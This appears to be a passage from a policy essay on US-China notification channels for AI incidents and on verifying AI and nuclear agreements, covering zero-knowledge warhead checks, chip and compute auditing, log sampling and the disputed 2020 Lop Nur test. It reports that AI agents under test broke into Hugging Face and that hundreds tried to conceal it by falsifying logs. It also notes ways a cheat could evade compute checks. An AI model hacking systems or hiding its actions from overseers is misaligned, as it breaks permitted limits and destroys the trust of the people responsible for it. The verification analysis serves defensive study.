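If the agent disabled a hospital, the company should contact the hospital immediately and tell Washington at the same time, rather than wait for the two governments to exchange messages.

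### When the victim notices first

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so the victim knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

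If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen an attack come from America with no explanation. A channel only for admissions would have been useless, because nobody in the United States yet had anything to admit. The channel should therefore also carry questions. Beijing could send the time of an attack and the internet addresses involved, and ask whether an American AI system was responsible. Washington would ask American developers to search their logs and reply within 24 hours with yes, no or "still looking".

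Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. A quick search could therefore have led to a false denial. When one side asks the other about an incident, the careful answer is "we have found no record of it", with a date for the next search.

Asking the other side about an intrusion also tells it that the victim has found the intruder. A government that suspects espionage may prefer to watch quietly and learn what the intruder wants, so it will probably ask only when it fears damage more than theft.

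After the first exchange, the sender should send updates on the promised dates, correct any earlier errors, and finish with a short account of the cause and the repair. The working group agreed in 2020 that the militaries should assess each crisis afterwards. The AI contact points could likewise review incidents once a year, as naval officers do for encounters at sea.

The channel will still be too slow for some incidents. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Machines could exchange several rounds of retaliation in the time it takes to translate a notice. A warning can only influence decisions that people still make, which is a good reason to keep automatic defences from striking back across a border.

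### Protecting what the notice contains

Triolo told VOA that whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Secrecy rules on both sides discourage leaks, but they don't stop the recipient from using what it learns. The two governments need to agree in writing to use a notice only to limit damage, repair systems and judge whether they are under attack. Neither should pass it to a competing company or use it to justify sanctions. The FBI shouldn't run the American end, because China restricts giving data to foreign police.

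Companies will want protection too, since a developer that reports its own accident could lose customers or face a ban in China. But Al-Sayed argues that a channel between governments can obscure safety failures that are the developer's responsibility. A confidentiality rule that binds only the foreign government can address both concerns. American regulators could still investigate and fine the company, and both governments could publish a summary after, say, 90 days. Companies would prefer complete secrecy, so reporting has to be compulsory.

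### False notices and silence

A government caught spying could claim that a faulty AI agent did it. Suppose Beijing finds an American intrusion and thinks there is an 80% chance that it was deliberate. After Beijing complains, Washington calls it an accident. If Washington would say this in 95% of real accidents and 30% of deliberate operations, Beijing should lower its estimate only to 56%, because a guilty government also has good reason to claim an accident.

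A notice is much more believable if it arrives before Beijing has found anything, because a spy agency would almost never reveal an operation that nobody has discovered. If we assume that the chance of a false notice is 2% and that American companies detect and report only half of their accidents in time, the probability of a deliberate intrusion falls to about 14%. A delay of even a few days can therefore remove most of the benefit of sending a notice.

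On the same figures, if Beijing finds an intrusion and has received no notice, the probability that the intrusion was deliberate rises from 80% to about 89%. The rise is small because American companies fail to report so many accidents in time. If they reported 95% of them in time, silence would push the probability to nearly 99%. A more reliable channel would therefore make the occasional missed accident more dangerous, because the other side would have learned to expect a warning. The two governments should agree not to treat a missing notice as proof that an intrusion was deliberate, and to ask about the intrusion before they respond.

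If Beijing doesn't acknowledge a notice within an hour, Washington should send it again through the embassy and, for the first class, through the military line. It should keep sending updates even if nobody replies, because Chinese officers may be reading them without permission to answer, and the information is still useful to them.

### Notices as intelligence

Each notice reveals something about the sender's AI, and a series of them would show how quickly American companies detect their own accidents and which kinds of systems their agents can get into. The monthly list can hide some of this by giving only the month of each event. For serious incidents, the exact date is worth revealing because the other side needs it to search its own records.

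A reply can reveal more than the notice it answers. If Beijing replies that it removed the intruder on the second day, Washington learns how well that network is defended. A government could also send a false notice to see which systems the other side switches off. The recipient should therefore send only a standard acknowledgement and check its systems without describing what it finds.

Incidents involving nuclear command are the most delicate. Suppose an American AI agent reaches a computer that American intelligence has identified as part of China's missile warning network. A notice giving the computer's address would let the Chinese repair it, but would also confirm that the Americans knew what the computer was for. Beijing might then move the network or start looking for a spy.

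Washington could send a vaguer version: "An AI system outside our control may have reached a military network in your north-west. Please do not treat a fault there as an attack." Chinese officers would take longer to act on this and might disconnect more equipment than necessary. But it contains the warning that matters most in the first hour, and Washington can send the address later if the fault spreads.

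## How to check a claim without seeing the secret

A government that receives a notice about an AI accident or a promise about nuclear command usually cannot verify it. Evidence would make the statement easier to believe, but in Coe and Vaynman's theory it may also show a rival where to strike. Physicists and computer scientists have tried to design checks that answer one question and reveal nothing else. One has worked in a laboratory, with metal cubes standing in for a warhead. The designs for AI are mostly untested, and there is no good design for checking human control of nuclear weapons.

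### From a claim to a failed check

Planning a check takes four decisions:

1. State the claim so that evidence could show it to be false.
2. Choose evidence that could do this.
3. Hide everything in that evidence that the check doesn't need.
4. Agree in advance what follows if the check fails.

Washington could tell Beijing that every model American companies have trained on more than 10,000 chips since January took an agreed test for biological dangers before its release. A single model that skipped the test would prove this false. That makes it a better claim than "American companies test their models responsibly", which no evidence could refute because the two sides could always disagree about what "responsibly" means. Inspectors could check the claim about the biological test against the companies' records of training and testing. They would need the dates and results, but not the models,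 their training data or the test questions.

Negotiators have reason not to put off the fourth decision, because honest countries fail checks too. If a check gives a false alarm 1% of the time, a country that obeys every rule and goes through 100 checks a year has a 63% chance of failing at least one, so it is sensible to respond to a first failure with a second check.

The governments also have to decide how to treat a refusal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement can define refusal itself as a violation. Penalties are less settled, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the question of which responses would be proportionate to later research.

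### A box with two lights

Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Detailed measurements of the radiation from the warhead's plutonium or uranium would help, but would also reveal a good deal about its design.

An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it automatically and displays only the conclusion, so the inspector never sees the reading. For example, a green light could mean that the container holds at least 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, and a red light that it doesn't.

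But both sides have to trust the box. The warhead's owner worries that the inspectors have hidden a memory chip in it to store the readings. The inspectors worry that the owner has rigged the green light to come on whatever the container holds. The two sides could build several identical boxes, use one at random and take another apart to check it, but a small change to a single chip is very hard to find. According to *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), engineers have found it difficult to build a box that both sides can trust.

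### Neutrons, bubbles and a random choice

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. They borrowed a method from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A person can convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ without revealing which is red. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Twenty correct answers in a row convince the friend, because someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would have about one chance in a million of giving them.

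For warheads, the three proposed shining a beam of neutrons through the object onto detectors. Some parts of a warhead stop more neutrons than others, so the detectors would normally record a picture of its insides. To prevent this, the owner first loads the detectors with the reverse of that picture. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of such methods, compares this to adding a positive image to its negative, which gives a flat grey.

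For example, each detector might count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way. If a genuine warhead lets 700 through at one spot and 300 at another, the owner loads those detectors with 500 and 900 beforehand. After the test both show 1,200, as if the warhead weren't there, so the inspector learns nothing about it. If a fake lets 900 through at the first spot, that detector shows 1,400. The inspector would notice, because chance typically moves a count of 1,200 by only about 35.

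The owner could still cheat by loading the detectors with the reverse picture of the fake. The full procedure is designed to catch this:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for instance from a missile on active duty, so that it is very likely to be genuine.
2. The owner presents other objects, claims that they are identical to the reference, and privately loads one set of detectors for each object, including the reference.
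3. The inspector chooses the angle and energy of the beam, and decides at random which detectors go behind which object.
4. Both sides measure the beam's strength, and then count the results together.
5. The inspector picks some of the detectors for another test, to make sure they work properly.

Suppose the owner brings nine fakes and loads nine sets of detectors to match them, plus one honest set for the reference. Every object passes cleanly only if the honest set ends up behind the reference, a one in ten chance. Philippe and colleagues also allow a 10% chance that the inspector misses a mismatch, which gives the owner a 19% chance of going undetected. If the two sides repeated the procedure with freshly loaded detectors, that chance would fall below 4%.

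Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at Princeton with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood. Their detectors were tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, so the detectors contain no electronics that someone could tamper with. An object identical to the reference gave a flat result, within the expected noise.

The team also tested four fakes and easily caught three of them, which were a mirror image of the reference, a version with an extra steel cube and a version with one steel cube missing. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to catch. A genuine object would produce a result as unusual as this fake's about once in 77 tests, so the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes of this size.

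Metal cubes are much simpler than warheads, and the team used no plutonium or uranium. The method also shows only that an object matches the reference, so the inspector has to be sure that the reference is genuine. This could be difficult in China, where an inspector who picked a missile might find that its warhead was stored elsewhere.

The method also protects the secret only if the owner follows the procedure. If the detectors and the object don't match, part of the design appears in the results. Philippe and colleagues see this as a deterrent to cheating, but it should worry an honest government too, because its technicians might load a detector wrongly.

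*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes another way to hide the measurement. The owner adds an "encrypting filter" whose composition the inspector doesn't know, so the inspector can at most work out the combined mass and isotopes of the filter and the object. The study covered plutonium parts from a disassembled weapon. The method depends on both sides keeping watch over the reference object from the moment they choose it.

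The United States and China have no treaty that would use either method. Both methods physically prevent the inspector from seeing the secret, so its owner doesn't have to trust the inspector to forget it. Engineers are trying to do something similar for AI.

### Counting chips and repeating their work

Anyone can copy a finished AI model onto a memory stick, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Those chips are much easier to find and count than software. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, say inspectors have to check both that a country's declared computing work was what the country claimed and that it did no large-scale work in secret.

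A check would begin with a list of chips and data centres. Sales records show where many chips went, and satellite photographs and electricity use can reveal large data centres. The list would have gaps, because smugglers have brought American chips into China and Chinese companies also make their own.

For each data centre on the list, inspectors could then compare the declared work with the most its chips could have done. A centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If its operator declares 240,000 chip-days of work, and inspectors estimate from power meters that the chips were idle for another 30,000, then 30,000 are unaccounted for. That is enough to run 1,000 chips all month on undeclared work.

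Another method uses signed logs. A chip, or a device attached to it, would record the chip's work and sign each entry with a secret key, so that the operator couldn't invent entries later. The operator could keep the log and give inspectors a hash instead, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the whole log. If someone later changed even one entry, the log would no longer match the hash.

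A chip's signature is only as trustworthy as its manufacturer. Each government would worry that a manufacturer from the other country had kept copies of the keys. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach.

A log can still describe the work falsely, so inspectors would need to repeat some of the training. They would pick a piece of it at random, such as one hour. The developer would load the code, the data and the model as it stood at the start of that hour onto a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and guard together. The cluster would repeat the hour's training and report only whether it ended with the same model.

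A trusted cluster is an information barrier for AI, and as with other information barriers, each side may suspect the other of tampering with it. The cluster must also accept small discrepancies, because two chips can round the same calculation slightly differently. A skilled cheat may be able to hide something within those discrepancies.

The same cluster could also run safety evaluations. An American company could load its model, and Chinese testers could load their private questions. The cluster would report only a pass or a fail, so neither side would see what the other had loaded.

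| Tool | What it could show | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which software and models ran | Some are common, such as a check that a chip starts only approved software; a version that rivals would trust does not exist |
| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | Whether the data fits the declared work | Mostly a proposal |
| Power meters, combined with repeated work on a trusted cluster | Whether the declared work is real and complete | Meters exist; mutually trusted clusters and the methods of analysis still need development |
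| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Secret data centres or false logs | Governments could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Intelligence agencies | The same | Already established |

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually become confident in such checks. For now, they expect a determined government to be able to get around the chips, taps and sensors. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and it covers only large-scale computing.

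The view that whistleblower programmes are relatively ready to use may be optimistic for China, which punishes people for telling foreigners state secrets. An American engineer could also face prosecution for revealing some secrets. Both governments would have to change their laws to exempt such reports, and Chinese engineers might still not trust the exemption.

Even a perfect check of computing work might not show whether a model is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on limits on the amount of computing used in training because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to check for it directly. It also assumes that governments strongly want to cooperate, which may not be true of Washington and Beijing.

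The two governments could still build a small trusted cluster now and test it with a Chinese model that anyone can download. A leak would then do no harm, and engineers from both countries would find out whether they could agree that a computer is secure.

### Twenty records out of a hundred

Inspectors can't repeat all of a company's work, which would take about as much computing as the company used. Fortunately, a modest random sample catches a good deal of cheating. Suppose a log has 100 records, 5 of which break the rules, and inspectors check 20 at random. They miss the cheating only if all 5 bad records are among the 80 they don't check. The chance of finding at least one is:

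1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 68%

That may be enough to deter a government. In the invented example for Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection reached about 39%. Inspectors who want to be 95% sure of finding a bad record would need to check 45 of the 100. Alternatively, they could keep checking 20 a month, which would give them a 97% chance of catching the cheating within three months if it continued at the same rate.

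The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of bad records, not on the length of the log. If 500 of 10,000 records break the rules, again 5%, checking about 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every bad record they check. If repeating the work exposes a bad record only 80% of the time, the chance of catching the cheat with 20 checks falls from 68% to about 59%. The cheat can also put all the forbidden work into one very large record, which 20 checks out of 100 would find only 20% of the time. Each record should cover the same amount of computing, so that a large forbidden job has to be spread over many records.

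The developer must hand over the hash of the log before anyone chooses the sample, or it could alter the chosen records. Neither side should control the choice, so the two sides can each write down a secret number, exchange sealed copies and then use the sum of the numbers to pick the records. This does not help against a data centre that keeps no log, because inspectors can only sample records they know about.

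### Why human control is different

Biden and Xi's promise in Lima that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons is too vague to refute. Negotiators could replace it with a sharper claim, such as "no computer can send a valid launch order without codes from two people." Finding one computer that could send an order without those codes would disprove the claim. But to look for one, inspectors would have to examine the software, the wiring and the people at every command post, and so would learn what an attacker would want to know.

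Even if a government let inspectors in, their findings might soon be out of date. An engineer could replace the software the day after they left, or change one setting so that the program no longer waited for the second code. Building a warhead takes a factory and specialised materials, but changing a setting takes a few minutes and doesn't show up in satellite images.

Inspectors could leave behind a device that raises an alarm whenever the software's hash changes. But every security update would set off the alarm, and no government is likely to accept a rival's device on its launch network. A mathematical proof that a program always waits for two codes wouldn't help much either, since it can't show that the computers in the bunker are running that program.

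Inspectors also can't rely on counting chips, because a program that sends a launch order when sensors stop responding could run on an ordinary office computer, with no data centre and very little electricity. The comparison method for warheads fails here too. It could perhaps show that two command posts run identical software, but inspectors would still need a reference they trusted, and they couldn't be sure they had found every post.

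People are even harder to inspect than machines, because the equipment can't show whether an officer thinks before approving what the screen recommends.

That leaves weaker kinds of evidence. One government could let visitors watch a drill at a mock command post, or explain how a retired system worked. Former insiders may also talk. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western analysts learned about Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, mainly from people who had worked on Soviet forces. But a government can't schedule such disclosures, and they may come decades late.

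Each government can also review its own systems for dangers and tell the other that it has done so. In 2021 Congress required an independent review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear weapons and command systems. NTI (2026) reports that former American officials and experts met Chinese counterparts in Beijing in November 2026 to discuss preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. A government could say who carried out its review and whether the review led to any changes. The other side couldn't verify this, but it would learn whether anyone was responsible for looking for dangers.

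### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

A government that accuses a rival of cheating has to decide how much to reveal about how it knows. On 6 February 2026, the US diplomat Thomas DiNanno said in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 test-ban treaty, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

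At first the United States gave the date but little evidence. The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, says the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). It found nothing that looked like a nuclear test that day. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, also found no sign of one in public earthquake data.

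On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. He also gave the exact time. The same day, the CTBTO said that its sensors had picked up two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Scientists at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, also found a signal. Outsiders could use the time to find the right place in their own data, and giving it exposed very little.

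The signal didn't settle whether the event was an explosion. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything else. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that the signal was consistent with an explosion but was weak and came from a single station, so the event might have been natural (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The CTBTO said the events were too small for it to assess their cause from its data alone.

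The United States could also have mistaken conventional explosives for a nuclear test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) from PISM, a Polish research institute. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off chemical explosives underground in September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests.

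The United States explains the weak signal by decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific report that found a cavity in salt had once made a test look 70 times smaller. The expected factor in hard rock was only 20 to 40. A signal that looked like 10 tonnes of TNT could therefore have come from 200 to 400 tonnes in hard rock, or 700 in salt. Liang says China's earlier tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the site's salt makes it suitable for decoupling.

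Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite photographs of one group of tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but the test could have taken place in another part of the site or left no mark on the surface.

American officials may have better evidence. An intercepted conversation or a Chinese informant could show that the event was a nuclear test, but revealing either would help China stop the leak and perhaps find the informant. When NPR asked Yeaw whether the United States had intelligence beyond the earthquake data, he declined to answer. PISM concludes that outsiders can't rule out a misreading unless the government fully declassifies its reports. It notes that the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test in 1997.

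Governments have sometimes decided to reveal such a source. In September 1983 the American ambassador to the United Nations played recordings of a Soviet fighter pilot who had shot down a South Korean airliner. The recordings left little doubt about who had fired, but they also showed Moscow how well Japanese listening posts could hear its pilots. A secret test in 2020 was less urgent, and American officials may reasonably have decided that convincing more people wasn't worth losing a source.

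The United States also stood to gain from the accusation, which makes outsiders want more proof. Financial News' *U.S. Cites "Evidence of Underground Nuclear Explosion at China's Lop Nur* (2026) reports that the United States was using the newly declassified information to press China and Russia to join arms control talks.

Part of the dispute may be over what the treaty bans. Lewis told NPR that the treaty doesn't define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it allows very small chain reactions. The United States takes it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction, and Liang says all the negotiators understood it that way. If Lewis is right, the United States could accuse China of a test and China could deny it without either side lying.

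The treaty provides ways to resolve such disputes, but countries can use them only after it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. Inspectors who went to Lop Nur now would also be looking for evidence from 2020.

Experts have suggested monitoring future tests with seismic instruments in or near the test sites, or with radiation detectors at the sites, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美据报私下探讨核武问题* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report on private talks between the two governments. Radiation detectors could help show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone can't do. If all five recognised nuclear powers accepted the same instruments, Beijing could agree without appearing to give in to an American accusation.

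CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that the two sides had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. One source said the Chinese had raised the idea first and the United States was open to discussing test sites too. This would be a change from 1990, when the US Energy Department refused to show Chinese officials its Nevada site. But Fakti's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China* reports that China later denied that such talks had taken place.

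### Promises that nobody can check

Nuclear testing is also the best argument for promises without full verification. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, but the United States hasn't carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and China's last acknowledged one was in 1996. Such a promise reveals almost no secrets, gives officials a reason to turn down a forbidden project, and makes a breach more embarrassing if it comes out.

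Sceptics can reply that a promise not to conduct large nuclear tests is a poor example of an unverified promise, because more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories would help to expose a violation. The doubts concern very small tests, which the sensors may miss. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a better comparison, because it has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

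The reply is strong, but governments break promises mostly when they expect to gain from it. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons it had promised to give up. Rombach (2026) points out in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* that China has an incentive to test because it has much less test data than the United States. Even so, a promise can be worth keeping when a rival may have broken it. Rombach argues that the United States should not resume testing, because Russia and China would benefit more than it would if the international norm against testing collapsed.

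Leaders have less to gain from breaking a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, because few of them would want a machine to start a war without them. The main exception is a leader who fears dying in a first strike and wants to be certain of striking back, as Soviet leaders did when they considered the Perimeter retaliation system. A Chinese or American promise is therefore fairly believable in peacetime but less so in a crisis.

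A promise can also fail to address a rival's other fears. The day after Trump joined Xi and Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought, he said that China was building nuclear weapons at a "hot and heavy" pace and would catch up with the United States within ten years (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). The declaration didn't limit the building of weapons, so China's buildup didn't break it.

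An unchecked promise is dangerous when a government treats it as verified. An American commander who knew that China had promised human control might plan less carefully for a false alarm in China's warning system, even though the promise does nothing to prevent one.
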